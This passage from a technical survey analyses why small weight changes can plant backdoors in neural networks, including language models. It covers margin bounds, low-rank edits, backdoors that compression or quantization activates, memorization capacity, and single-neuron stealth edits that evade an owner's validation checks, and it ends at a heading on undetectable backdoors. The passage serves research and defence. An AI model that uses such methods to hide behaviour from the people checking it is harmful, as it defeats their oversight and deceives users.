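and the weight change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W R = S$. Evans and Tanner prove that the smallest such change is

$$\Delta W^* = S R^{\dagger},$$

where $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. "Smallest" refers to the Euclidean norm.

Every solution has the form $SR^\dagger + Q$, where $QR = 0$, so $Q$ has no effect on these inputs. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and any nonzero $Q$ makes the change longer. The shortest solution is therefore $SR^\dagger$.

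The factor $S$ depends on the later layers. If they amplify a movement tenfold in the relevant direction, the chosen layer needs to shift its output only a tenth as far. The factor $R^\dagger$ depends on the earlier layers. For a single input with feature vector $z$, it is $z^\top/\|z\|^2$, and the norm of the weight change is

$$\|\Delta W^*\| = \frac{\|S\|}{\|z\|}.$$

Longer features need a smaller change, because the layer multiplies each change in a weight by the feature it acts on.

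With several inputs, the pseudoinverse $R^\dagger$ can become large. If two inputs have almost the same features but need different shifts, the weight change must be large to produce those shifts from the small difference between the features. In this case, $R$ has a small singular value (a factor by which it stretches some direction), and $R^\dagger$ divides by it.

### An example in the final layer

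The final layer has no later layers to run backwards, so $S$ is the change in the logits. Suppose an input has a margin of 2 and a feature vector of length 20. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the correct logit by 1 and raises its nearest rival by 1. That moves the logits by $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$, so the weight change has norm $1.41/20 \approx 0.07$. This produces a tie, and any further movement in the same direction flips the prediction. For a margin $\gamma$ and feature vector $z$, the norm is $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,\|z\|)$. If the attacker wants a class other than the nearest rival, the gap is wider, and the planted label's logit must also exceed those of the classes in between.

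The same weight change acts on every other input. For a clean input with features $c$, the logits move by

$$\Delta W^* c = S\,\frac{z^\top c}{\|z\|^2}.$$

If $c$ and $z$ have the same norm, this is the original logit change multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. An input whose feature vector is perpendicular to $z$ is unaffected, and unrelated feature vectors in a high-dimensional space are often close to perpendicular. The reasons for this are part of the capacity account.

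An attacker could also require the clean input's logits to stay exactly the same. Evans and Tanner's setting allows this, because $R$ can include inputs whose outputs must not change. The weight change can then use only the part of $z$ that is perpendicular to $c$. The table gives the formulas' values for the example above, with both feature vectors of length 20.

| Cosine between triggered and clean features | Movement of the clean input's logit gap | Norm of the change if the clean logits must stay fixed |
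|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.162 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.501 |

At a cosine of 0.5, protecting the clean input costs almost nothing. At 0.99 it makes the change seven times as long.

The high cosines matter because the most similar clean input is often the same photograph or review without the trigger. If the trigger hardly alters the features, a small change to the final layer cannot separate the two versions. Many networks also apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the final layer. No feature is then negative, so the cosines cannot be negative either, and the feature vectors of two inputs are perpendicular only if they share no active feature.

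Changing the weights of one layer usually cannot leave its output unchanged on every clean input. Once the clean features span the whole feature space, any weight change alters the layer's output on at least one clean input, and the formula gives a least-squares compromise. However, a clean input can keep its label even when its logits change. For example, an input with a margin of 2 and a cosine of 0.5 ends with a margin of at least 1. The margin account therefore explains unchanged predictions more easily than unchanged logits.

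### Why the change can have low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Evans and Tanner show that if only the inputs in a set $\mathcal{S}$ are to get new outputs, then

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W^*) \le \min\{|\mathcal{S}|,\ \operatorname{rank}(R)\}.$$

The shift matrix $S$ has non-zero columns only for the altered inputs, so its rank is at most the number of those inputs, and multiplying by $R^\dagger$ cannot raise the rank. Changing the output on five inputs therefore requires a weight change of rank at most five, even in a layer with thousands of rows and columns.

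A backdoor has to work on far more than five inputs, but its rank can be lower still, because many triggered inputs can share the same shift. Suppose that the trigger adds the same vector $\tau$ to the features of every input, and that $\tau$ is perpendicular to all the clean features. The single change

$$\Delta W = \frac{s\,\tau^\top}{\|\tau\|^2}$$

then moves the logits of every triggered input by $s$ and leaves every clean input alone. It has rank one and norm $\|s\|/\|\tau\|$. If the triggered features have length 20 and $\tau$ has length 10, a logit movement of 1.41 requires a norm of 0.14. That is twice the minimum for a single input, but it works for all triggered inputs with a margin of up to 2. If $\tau$ has length 1, the norm rises to 1.41.

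In this idealised case, as in the loss-landscape account, the triggers that work best produce a strong response in directions where clean inputs produce none. An attacker who changes only the final layer therefore needs the earlier layers of the untampered network to react to the trigger already. If they don't, the attacker has to change an earlier layer so that it does.

The rank bound applies to the smallest change. An attacker who uses ordinary training won't necessarily produce that change, so a backdoor in practice may have a higher rank than the theorem requires. This matters to anyone trying to read a trigger from the weights.

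### A lower bound for the whole network

Garg and colleagues' attacks changed all layers at once, and Evans and Tanner have no closed formula for that case. But Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes to more layers cannot increase the smallest total change, since an attacker can always leave the extra layers alone. The single-layer formula therefore gives an upper limit on the minimum for the whole network.

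For a limit from below, they use the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest amount by which the logits on a given input can move per unit of weight change. A flip requires the gap between two logits to close by at least the margin $\gamma$. When the logits move by a given length, the gap between two of them changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times that length. Any weight perturbation $\Delta\theta$ that flips the prediction must therefore satisfy

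$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\,L\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2 .$$

If only the final layer changes, $L$ is the length of the feature vector. With $\gamma = 2$ and $L = 20$, the bound gives a minimum of 0.07, the same as the exact formula.

There is a version for other norms too. For the maximum norm, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2, and $L$ depends on the sum of the sizes of a logit's slopes over all the weights. A network with more weights can therefore have a larger $L$ in this norm, even if each weight affects the logits no more than before. This fits the 2020 finding that the same tight limit per weight allowed more successful attacks on deeper ResNets, though nobody measured $L$ in those networks.

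*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) had already bounded how far the margin can fall when one layer, several chosen layers or all layers change by a limited amount. According to Evans and Tanner, those bounds are much looser because they multiply the norms of the layers after the altered one and assume the worst case at each. An exact test for the whole network is probably infeasible in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that certifying a ReLU network against every fault within given limits on its weights can be as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. Garg and colleagues' limit on each weight is one such limit.

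### How the formulas perform

Evans and Tanner checked the exact formula on a five-layer network trained to sort points in a plane into four classes. They chose a new output for one point and constructed the smallest change that would produce it. The network used LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero and is therefore invertible. This tested the mathematics under favourable conditions, so it provides little evidence of how well the formula describes a large classifier.

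A more demanding test used a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier) with a backdoor that pruning activates. Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs. For one input with a margin of 2.55, the researchers estimated $L$ at about 564, so the bound rules out a flip by any weight change shorter than about 0.0032.

| Share of weights pruned | Norm of the weight change | Largest margin the bound allows it to overcome | Margin after pruning |
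|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% pruning, the bound rules out a flip, and none occurred. The output flipped at 17%, when the weight change was about 29 times the minimum length that the bound requires for a flip. This gap is consistent with the bound, which assumes that the whole change points in the most damaging direction. Changes made by pruning may not.

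Evans and Tanner overstate their result when they describe it as a provable pruning threshold. They estimate $L$ from the network's slopes at the current weights, but the slopes may grow as the weights move. They also compute it by power iteration, which approaches the largest slope from below, so the estimate can be too small. A provable threshold would need an $L$ guaranteed to be large enough along the whole path the weights take.

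The 10% figure does not hold for other copies of the network either. When the researchers trained several ResNet18s in the same way and pruned 10% of the weights, attack success averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. This wide spread means the backdoor was almost fully active in some copies and dormant in others.

The direction of a weight change can matter far more than its length. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports that random noise at a level of 0.01 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. If 0.01 is the standard deviation of the noise on each of the network's roughly 11 million weights, the noise had a total length of about 33, more than 300 times that of the pruning change that flipped the classification of the image above. The two networks may differ in scale, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Random noise this long can leave most classifications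 correct because almost all of its length is in directions that barely affect any given output, whereas an attacker can choose the direction.

The most sensitive layer is harder to predict. In the noise experiment, a classifier that compared images by their features kept 84% accuracy, so the final layer was more fragile than the features it received. Evans and Tanner calculated the smallest weight change that could alter the output, separately for each layer of a deep network. This minimum was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose gradually with depth and fell again in the last. But in Phi-2, a language model with 32 blocks of layers, they estimated that later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. Both results agree with the theory, in which sensitivity depends on the features and on the later layers, neither of which has to vary with depth in a fixed way.

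### Compression as the small change

Compressing a network changes its weights slightly, and users expect it to behave as before. An attacker can prepare a network with a dormant backdoor that compression activates. The margin account explains how this is possible, and low-rank compression is the clearest example.

Any weight matrix is a sum of components, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. Compression to rank $k$ keeps the $k$ strongest components. Let $d$ be the vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for its nearest rival and 0 elsewhere. If the matrix belongs to the final layer, compression lowers the margin of an input with features $z$ by

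$$s_k = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i\,(d^\top u_i)(v_i^\top z),$$

and the prediction flips when $s_k$ exceeds the original margin. A discarded component matters only if the input's features contain its input direction and its output direction distinguishes the two classes. A backdoor can therefore stay dormant when the weak components hold back the planted label on triggered inputs.

Evans and Tanner tested this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16, another common image classifier. With the final matrix at its full rank of 10, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time, which is chance level. At rank 8, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

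They also calculated the margins for one clean and one triggered image in a classifier with this kind of backdoor. When they discarded only the weakest component, the clean image's margin fell by 4.34, from 19.24 to 14.90, and the triggered image's margin fell by 16.74, from 8.21 to −8.53. The formula requires this result, but two images cannot show how wide the separation is for other images.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits has a similar effect. For a VGG16 with a backdoor that rounding activates, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% at 8 bits and 90.3% at 4 bits, where the coarser rounding moves the weights further. In other networks in the experiment, the backdoor was already active at 8 bits, so there is no common threshold.

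*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes harmful behaviour that three pruning methods activated in five language models. Evans and Tanner later activated a backdoor in RoBERTa, a language model they used to answer questions about a text. Removing 5% of its weights raised attack success from 1.0% to 99.7%. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), rounding the weights activates the hidden behaviour without a secret pattern in the prompt. A user of the compressed model could therefore encounter the behaviour on ordinary inputs, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense.

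These experiments show that a network with an active backdoor can have nearly the same weights as one without. Because the attacker prepared both networks, the experiments do not show that compressing an honestly trained network would give it a backdoor.

### Limits of the exact theory

Local invertibility is a strong assumption. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the original number can't be recovered. The formula still applies if all the numbers are positive both before and after the change, since ReLU then leaves them unchanged. Pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring numbers with their maximum or average, also loses information. Evans and Tanner handle pooling by picking one possible set of original numbers, which gives a change that works but may not be the smallest.

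A similar difficulty arises when a wide layer leads to only a few logits. Many different shifts in the wide layer produce the same logits, and they can require weight changes of different sizes. The formula gives the smallest change for one chosen shift, so finding the smallest overall would require comparing all the shifts and all the outputs that count as a flip.

Using a linear approximation of Phi-2 around its current weights, Evans and Tanner estimate that compression to about rank 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the texts they examined. The Lipschitz bound guarantees this only down to about rank 2,100. They call the linear version a tool for sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate, and its estimate evidently gives no assurance about a tampered copy. In a copy of Phi-2 with a prepared backdoor, they compressed one matrix in each of the 32 blocks to rank 2,000.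 Attack success rose from 14.0% to 99.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 55.0%.

The most important limitation is that each margin bound applies to only one input. A weight change that flips a thousand triggered inputs must be at least as large as the largest minimum change for any one of them, and it may have to be much larger. If the inputs need changes in conflicting directions, no small change will flip them all. The assumption of a shared vector $\tau$ rules out this conflict. Whether real triggers produce something like $\tau$ depends on the features of trained networks and cannot be determined from the bound.

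### What the account predicts

For a minimal change to the final layer, the theory predicts which clean inputs will be disturbed. Each input's logits should move in proportion to the inner product of its features with the triggered features. Researchers could calculate these products before changing the weights, then compare them with how the logits actually move. If the two clearly matched, the theory would explain which clean inputs lose consistency as well as how much is lost on average. Otherwise, the result would suggest that the attacker's training had found a change very different from the minimal one.

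A related test is to keep only the few strongest components of the weight difference in each layer. If a working backdoor is close to the minimal change, those components should be enough to reproduce it. If the backdoor needs hundreds of components to work, that would count against the low-rank explanation for that attack, though not against the theorem.

Wider margins should make a backdoor harder to implant, but only if they are wide relative to the output's sensitivity to weight changes. Doubling every weight in the final layer doubles all the margins without changing any prediction. The smallest change to that layer that would alter a prediction also doubles, so it stays the same as a percentage of the weights. A fair comparison between networks would divide the margin by $L$ and state the change relative to the original weights.

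In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on a small set of clean images, requiring the suspected planted label to score below the best other class by a set margin. In a ResNet18, attack success was 98.9% before fine-tuning and 92.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With required margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10, it fell to 69.6%, 42.8%, 36.0% and 4.8%, while clean accuracy stayed near 96%. In a vision transformer, attack success at the same margins was 83.8%, 21.4%, 2.9% and 3.4%.

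This trend would be expected if the trigger adds a limited amount to the planted logit, so that a wide enough margin keeps the output from changing. But the fine-tuning may also have weakened the network's response to the trigger. Measuring how much the trigger raises the planted logit before and after fine-tuning would separate the two effects. The experiment also widened the margins of networks that already had a backdoor. A direct test would widen the margins of clean networks first, then measure how large a weight perturbation an attacker needs to implant a backdoor.

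The bound also applies to whether a backdoor survives later training. Once the backdoor is in place, the planted label has its own margin on each triggered input. Later training must move the weights by at least that margin divided by $\sqrt2 L$ before the model stops giving the input the planted label. Among networks with similar $L$, those with larger margins for the planted label should therefore keep the backdoor through longer fine-tuning or higher learning rates, provided that the training moves their weights in similar directions. Training could also move the weights much further than the minimum and leave the backdoor intact, because the outcome depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

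## The capacity account: large models have room for behaviour that clean data never tests

According to the margin account, a weight change has little effect on a clean input whose features are nearly perpendicular to those of triggered inputs. Two theories explain why a large model is likely to have directions in its feature space that clean data leaves unused. One, from learning theory, counts the extra behaviours a class of models can hold on top of its task. The other, from high-dimensional geometry, shows that an attacker can alter a single neuron and, with high probability, leave every output on an unknown test set unchanged.

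### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study an attacker who adds mislabelled examples containing a trigger to the training set but does not edit the weights directly. Inputs have one of two labels, 1 or −1, and some model $h^*$ in the available class $\mathcal{H}$ labels every input correctly. The user picks the model in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The trigger must not change an input's true label; for example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the chosen model fits the clean data and gives the attacker's target label to nearly all triggered inputs from the other class.

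Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean inputs. The class can memorize $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some model $\hat h$ in the class satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1 .$$

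The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. Clean inputs must fall in the sets with probability zero, because otherwise some choice of labels would force $\hat h$ to disagree with $h^*$ on clean data. The sets are therefore irrelevant to the task. Capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Capacity measures only the part of this flexibility that the task leaves unused.

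Manoj and Blum apply the definition to one set per allowed trigger, made by adding that trigger to every input with the label under attack. A successful poisoning attack exists if and only if the hypothesis class can memorize at least one of these sets. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once.

For a single trigger, the condition nearly restates the problem, because it requires a model that is right on clean inputs and wrong on triggered ones, which is what a backdoored model is. The sufficiency theorem adds that ordinary training will find such a model. The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the VC dimension and the desired success rate but not with the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny. An attacker who sets the weights directly doesn't need training to find the model, so the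 useful result for them is that capacity determines whether the class contains a suitable function.

### When the data fill only a subspace

The linear classifier shows where spare capacity comes from. Suppose that inputs have $d$ coordinates but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The classifier outputs the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w$ lies in that subspace, and the trigger adds a vector $\eta$ perpendicular to the subspace. The attacker changes the weights to $w + a\eta$. The scores become

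$$(w+a\eta)^\top x = w^\top x, \qquad (w+a\eta)^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + a\|\eta\|^2 .$$

Every clean score stays the same, which is a stronger condition than equal accuracy or even agreement on labels. Every triggered input gets the label 1 once $a\|\eta\|^2$ exceeds the size of the largest clean score. Each unused direction can carry its own backdoor, so the capacity is at least $d - s$. With 1,000 coordinates and data in a 200-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least 800.

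The attacker may not need to know the subspace. Manoj and Blum prove that a random vector works as a trigger with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $d$ is at least of order $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance from a clean input to the decision boundary. This is because most of a random vector's length lies outside the data's subspace when the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the used ones.

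However, a capacity of 800 does not determine how far the weights have to move. The change $a\eta$ has length $B/\|\eta\|$, where $B$ is the size of the largest clean score. As in the margin account, a weaker trigger therefore needs a larger change, even at the same capacity.

Capacity also cannot explain why Garg and colleagues' attack on the film-review network failed under a tight limit on how much each weight could change but succeeded under a looser one, since both runs used the same architecture and data.

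### When there is no room

Capacity is zero for some simple classes of classifier. In one example, the classifier's boundary is a flat surface through the origin, and the clean data have positive probability in every small ball inside a solid convex region. To relabel even one input in the region, the attacker has to tilt the boundary past it. The tilt also relabels everything in the wedge between the old and new boundaries, including some clean inputs.

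This result rules out only a perfect backdoor. A thin wedge may contain one clean input in a thousand, and few users would notice the extra errors. Manoj and Blum require agreement with probability 1, but the networks that Garg and colleagues altered often lost a point or more of accuracy, so zero capacity doesn't rule out the kind of backdoor they implanted.

Capacity can stay above zero even when the data cover the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that may change sign at most $d$ times. If the true function changes sign $s$ times, capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Relabelling a single point takes two sign changes, one to switch to the wrong label and one to switch back. A class that permits ten sign changes can therefore memorize at least four points when the true function has two. Clean inputs almost never land exactly on those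 points, so the spare capacity comes from the class being too flexible, even though the data have no gap.

Limiting the size of the weights can also remove room for a backdoor. Suppose the user requires every example to score at least 1 on the correct side and allows a weight vector of length at most $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now the largest separation that the clean data permit. A trigger of length at most $\gamma$ can then change a score by at most 1, which can bring a score of 1 down to 0 but not to the −1 that the planted label requires. No permitted classifier fits the poisoned set, and the failure to fit alerts the user. The attack needs a longer trigger or larger weights, much as in the calculation with $B/\|\eta\|$.

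### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The geometric theory starts from concentration of measure, the principle that a quantity depending a little on each of many coordinates rarely strays far from its average. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in $n$ dimensions is an example. If the axes are rotated so that the fixed vector lies along one of them, the cosine is the random vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the random vector's $n$ coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages $1/n$, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.03 in 1,000.

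Much larger cosines are exponentially rare. The directions whose cosine with the fixed vector exceeds $t$ form a cap on the unit sphere. For $t$ up to about 0.7, the solid cone from the origin to that cap fits inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, so the cone takes up at most $(1-t^2)^{n/2}$ of the unit ball's volume. This is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Counting negative cosines as well gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\cos| > t\,\big] \le 2e^{-nt^2/2} .$$

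For $n = 1{,}000$ and $t = 0.3$, the exponent is 45 and the bound is $2e^{-45}$, or about $6\times10^{-20}$. With a million clean inputs and one random trigger direction, adding the bounds for each input shows that the chance of any input having a cosine above 0.3 in absolute value is at most about $6\times10^{-14}$. This holds even if the clean inputs aren't independent of one another. In 100 dimensions the same bound is 2.2% per input, which rules out very little when there are a million inputs.

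### One altered neuron and an unknown test set

*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) uses this geometry to prove a theorem about tampering with a model. The model's owner keeps a secret validation set of at most $M$ inputs and checks that the model still gives the original outputs on them. An attacker wants to change the output on one trigger input without failing the check. The theorem assumes that the features of all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and that the attacker can draw the trigger's features, $x'$, uniformly at random from that ball.

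The altered neuron takes the inner product of an input's features with $x'$ and outputs zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold lies below $\|x'\|^2$, so the trigger activates the neuron. A validation input with features $x_i$ is certain to leave it silent if $x_i^\top x' < \gamma\|x'\|^2$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The check can therefore go wrong only if

$$x_i^\top x' \ge \gamma\|x'\|^2, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \Big\|x' - \frac{x_i}{2\gamma}\Big\| \le \frac{\|x_i\|}{2\gamma} .$$

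In other words, $x'$ would have to land in a particular ball of radius at most $1/(2\gamma)$. That ball contains at most $(1/2\gamma)^n$ of the unit ball's volume. Adding up the chances for $M$ validation inputs shows that the attack passes the check with probability at least

$$1 - M\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right)^{n} .$$

If the neuron uses ReLU, its output on those inputs is exactly zero, so no validation output changes. This assumes that the neuron was added to the network or replaced one that had no effect on the validation set.

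The formula scales linearly with the number of validation inputs but exponentially with the dimension, so the dimension soon dominates. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the table shows how large the validation set must be before the guarantee disappears.

| Dimension $n$ | Validation inputs at which the guarantee reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 10 | 360 |
| 20 | 130,000 |
| 50 | $6\times10^{12}$ |
| 100 | $3\times10^{25}$ |

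As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this number approaches $2^n$. Tyukin and colleagues conclude that such changes are hard to spot without verification sets of exponential size. The theorem shows only that a smaller set will probably miss the change, not that a set of size $2^n$ would find it. It also covers only an owner who checks outputs. An owner who has kept a hash of the original weights, a short code computed from them, can detect the change without running the model. Someone who downloads an altered model and has never seen the original can't make that comparison.

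### Dimension and the size of the change

The features $x'$ must belong to a real input, and an attacker may only be able to find an input whose features are close to $x'$. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) includes this error in its bounds. In a worked case with 200 dimensions and 2,500 validation inputs, the guaranteed success rate is 95.6% when the trigger's features miss their target by 1% of its length, and 10.5% when they miss by 5%. At 10%, the bound gives no guarantee. If the features of clean inputs are also assumed not to be concentrated in any small region, the guaranteed rates rise to 99.9%, 99.0% and 88.6%.

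The 2021 paper also shows that the success probability can approach 1 in any fixed dimension if the attacker can hit the target exactly and faces no limit on the weights. The threshold then sits just below the trigger's response, so the neuron needs very large weights to turn the small excess into a useful output. In a higher dimension, a lower threshold is safe and smaller weights are enough. This is the more useful result for explaining why *small* changes work, because it shows how dimension affects the size of the weights the attacker needs.

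Tyukin and colleagues tested single-neuron changes on two image tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all 20 attacks that added a neuron passed the check, as did 17 of the 20 that replaced an existing one. Only the replacements count as weight perturbations of the original network, because adding a neuron makes the network larger. Confining the attack to a lower-dimensional part of the feature space cut the successes to 10 and 8. The counts returned to 20 and 17 when the trigger's features lay further from those of the image it resembled. Both shifts agree with the bounds, although each setting had only 20 trials.

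Replacing a neuron goes unnoticed only if the original had little effect on the network's output. Tyukin and colleagues found that 85 of the 128 neurons in a late layer of a CIFAR-10 network could each be deleted without changing the answer on any of 1,000 validation images. They also trained 100 MNIST networks at each of several widths. Deleting one of the least influential neurons changed nothing in over 90% of the networks whose layer had 400 neurons, and in over 60% of those with only 10. These results are direct evidence that these networks have unused capacity, and that wider layers have more of it.

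Still, changing one neuron is a small change only in the number of weights involved. The theorem allows the new incoming weights to be far from the old ones. A limit on how much each weight can change, like the one Garg and colleagues imposed, might rule this out. The geometric theory comes closer than memorization capacity to explaining why backdoored weights can be near the original ones, because it gives an actual set of weights, but it does not bound their distance from the originals in the norms that the 2020 attacks used.

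### How many dimensions do real models use?

The original theorem does not require the features of real inputs to be spread evenly over a sphere. The validation inputs can lie anywhere in the ball, even in a tight cluster, because only the trigger is random. The theorem does assume that some input produces features in any direction the attacker draws, which is doubtful. In the CIFAR-10 network, only about 9 of 128 features were non-zero for an average image, so the attacker had far fewer than 128 dimensions to work with. In that network, 13 of 20 attacks passed the check, all of them using an added neuron.

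Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, replace the number of coordinates with a dimension that one can measure. For two prompts drawn at random, with features $x$ and $y$, they define the intrinsic dimension at threshold $t$ as

$$n(t) = -1 - \log_2 \Pr\big[\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge t\big] .$$

For points spread evenly through a ball, $n(0)$ equals the ordinary dimension. Sutton and colleagues scale the features to length 1, in which case $\langle x-y, y\rangle$ is the cosine minus 1. The definition then depends only on how often two random prompts have almost parallel features. They prove that a random prompt activates a neuron built for one fixed trigger with probability at most

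$$2^{-(1+n)/2},$$

with $n$ taken at a threshold that depends on the neuron's sensitivity. Substituting the definition shows that this is the square root of the chance that two random prompts are too similar. If one pair in a million is that similar, at most one prompt in a thousand sets off the neuron. A guarantee of one in a million requires an intrinsic dimension of about 39.

They estimated this dimension in three pretrained language models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, using 20,000 Wikipedia prompts. It was typically much lower than the number of coordinates, starting low in early layers and peaking about halfway through. The altered neurons followed the same pattern, and in middle and later layers virtually no other prompt in the test data activated them. This supports the theory in models far larger than the image classifiers. However, 20,000 prompts give about 200 million pairs,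 so even if no pair is too similar, the sample can't guarantee a bound much below one in 14,000.

Sutton and colleagues also found that replacing a neuron slightly disturbed the model's output on ordinary prompts. In later layers, most of this disturbance came from losing the old neuron rather than adding the new one. These layers therefore had a lot of room for new behaviour, but the neurons being replaced were not entirely unused.

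Other measurements show how unevenly language models use their feature space. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann examined 21 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). At the layers they singled out, the cosine similarity between two random internal states averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, whereas evenly spread vectors would average zero. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for the raw states of a small Mamba model.

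A narrow cone of this kind means that a backdoor needs larger weights, but it need not prevent one. Suppose that each feature vector has length 1 and consists of a component shared by all inputs plus an individual component, and that the individual components are perpendicular to one another and to the shared one. An average cosine of 0.99 means that the individual components have length 0.1. A neuron can respond to the individual component alone, but that component is only a tenth as long as the full vector, so the neuron's weights must be ten times as large. At the same cosine, the margin account gave a factor of seven for protecting a single clean input. Protecting very many raises the factor to ten.

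The number of dimensions a model uses depends heavily on how they are counted. Holmström and colleagues found that capturing 98% of the variation between internal states took 2 directions in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B, although random states in both models had an average cosine of 0.99. The directions left out of such a count can still carry information. In several models with a count of 2, a simple classifier could not identify a text's language from the two dominant directions, but it was right 96% to 99% of the time using the remaining ones. A backdoor could respond to weak directions too, so a count based on variation can badly understate a model's room for hidden behaviour.

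Measurements of how intrinsic dimension changes with depth also disagree. In preliminary tests on 100 prompts, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that intrinsic dimension fell from layer to layer, while the separation between different prompts grew. Sutton and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers. The two works define intrinsic dimension differently, and the theorem about false activation applies only to the definition based on separation.

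### From one input to a pattern

The stealth-attack theorems concern a single trigger input or a small set of them, while a pixel patch or a rare word is meant to work on any input. Manoj and Blum's theory covers a pattern added to every input, but it gives no weights for a deep network. A simple extension connects the two. Suppose, as in the margin account, that the pattern adds the same vector $\tau$ to every input's features. Suppose also that clean features have length 1 and that their cosine with $\tau$ always lies between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. A neuron that measures the component along $\tau$ then gives at most 0.3 on clean inputs and at least $\|\tau\| - 0.3$ on triggered ones, so a single threshold separates all clean inputs from all triggered ones if $\|\tau\|$ exceeds 0.6.

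The orthogonality calculation shows that the condition on cosines is very likely to hold in 1,000 dimensions if $\tau$ points in a random direction. The assumption of a shared vector is again the doubtful part, and Tyukin and Sutton's experiments don't settle whether it holds, because they used individual images and prompts as triggers.

### Predictions

The capacity account predicts that wider models can carry more separate backdoors. A direct test would keep the task and training data fixed, widen the model, and count how many triggers an attacker can implant before clean-input consistency falls. In the linear case, the count depends on $d-s$, not on $d$ alone, so a larger model trained on correspondingly more varied data might have no more room than a small one. The number of parameters alone should therefore predict vulnerability poorly.

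Within one model, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension should allow a more selective change. Sutton and colleagues' results are consistent with this for single prompts. A pattern that works on many inputs is a harder test. If the rate of false activations for such patterns did not fall in layers with higher intrinsic dimension, the geometric theory would explain single-input attacks but not ordinary backdoors.

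Defences that reduce capacity should make tampering harder or more visible. Tyukin and colleagues recommend narrower layers, lower-dimensional feature spaces, and pruning redundant neurons. In their MNIST networks, losing a neuron did more damage when the layer was narrow, so an attacker would find it harder to hide a replacement. But even with 10 neurons in the layer, most networks had a redundant neuron. Pruning also changes the weights, which can activate an existing backdoor, as explained in the margin account.

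Manoj and Blum propose a different defence, which trains the model to give the right label under every allowed trigger. They prove that, with enough data, the user either obtains a model that resists those triggers or discovers that the training set is corrupt. This works against poisoned data because it restricts which model the user ends up with, but the architecture can still represent the same functions, so an attacker who alters the weights afterwards still has all the spare capacity. If the capacity account is right, robust training alone should give little protection against later tampering, while adding a backdoor to a narrower architecture should reduce clean accuracy more.

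## The cryptographic account: some backdoors are provably undetectable

The stealth theorem of Tyukin and colleagues covers an owner who chooses the test inputs in advance. A more determined tester could choose each input based on earlier answers, or could read the weights. Cryptography can hide some backdoors from these testers too. Cryptographers assume that some computational problem is too hard to solve in practice, then prove that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve that problem.

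### Computational indistinguishability

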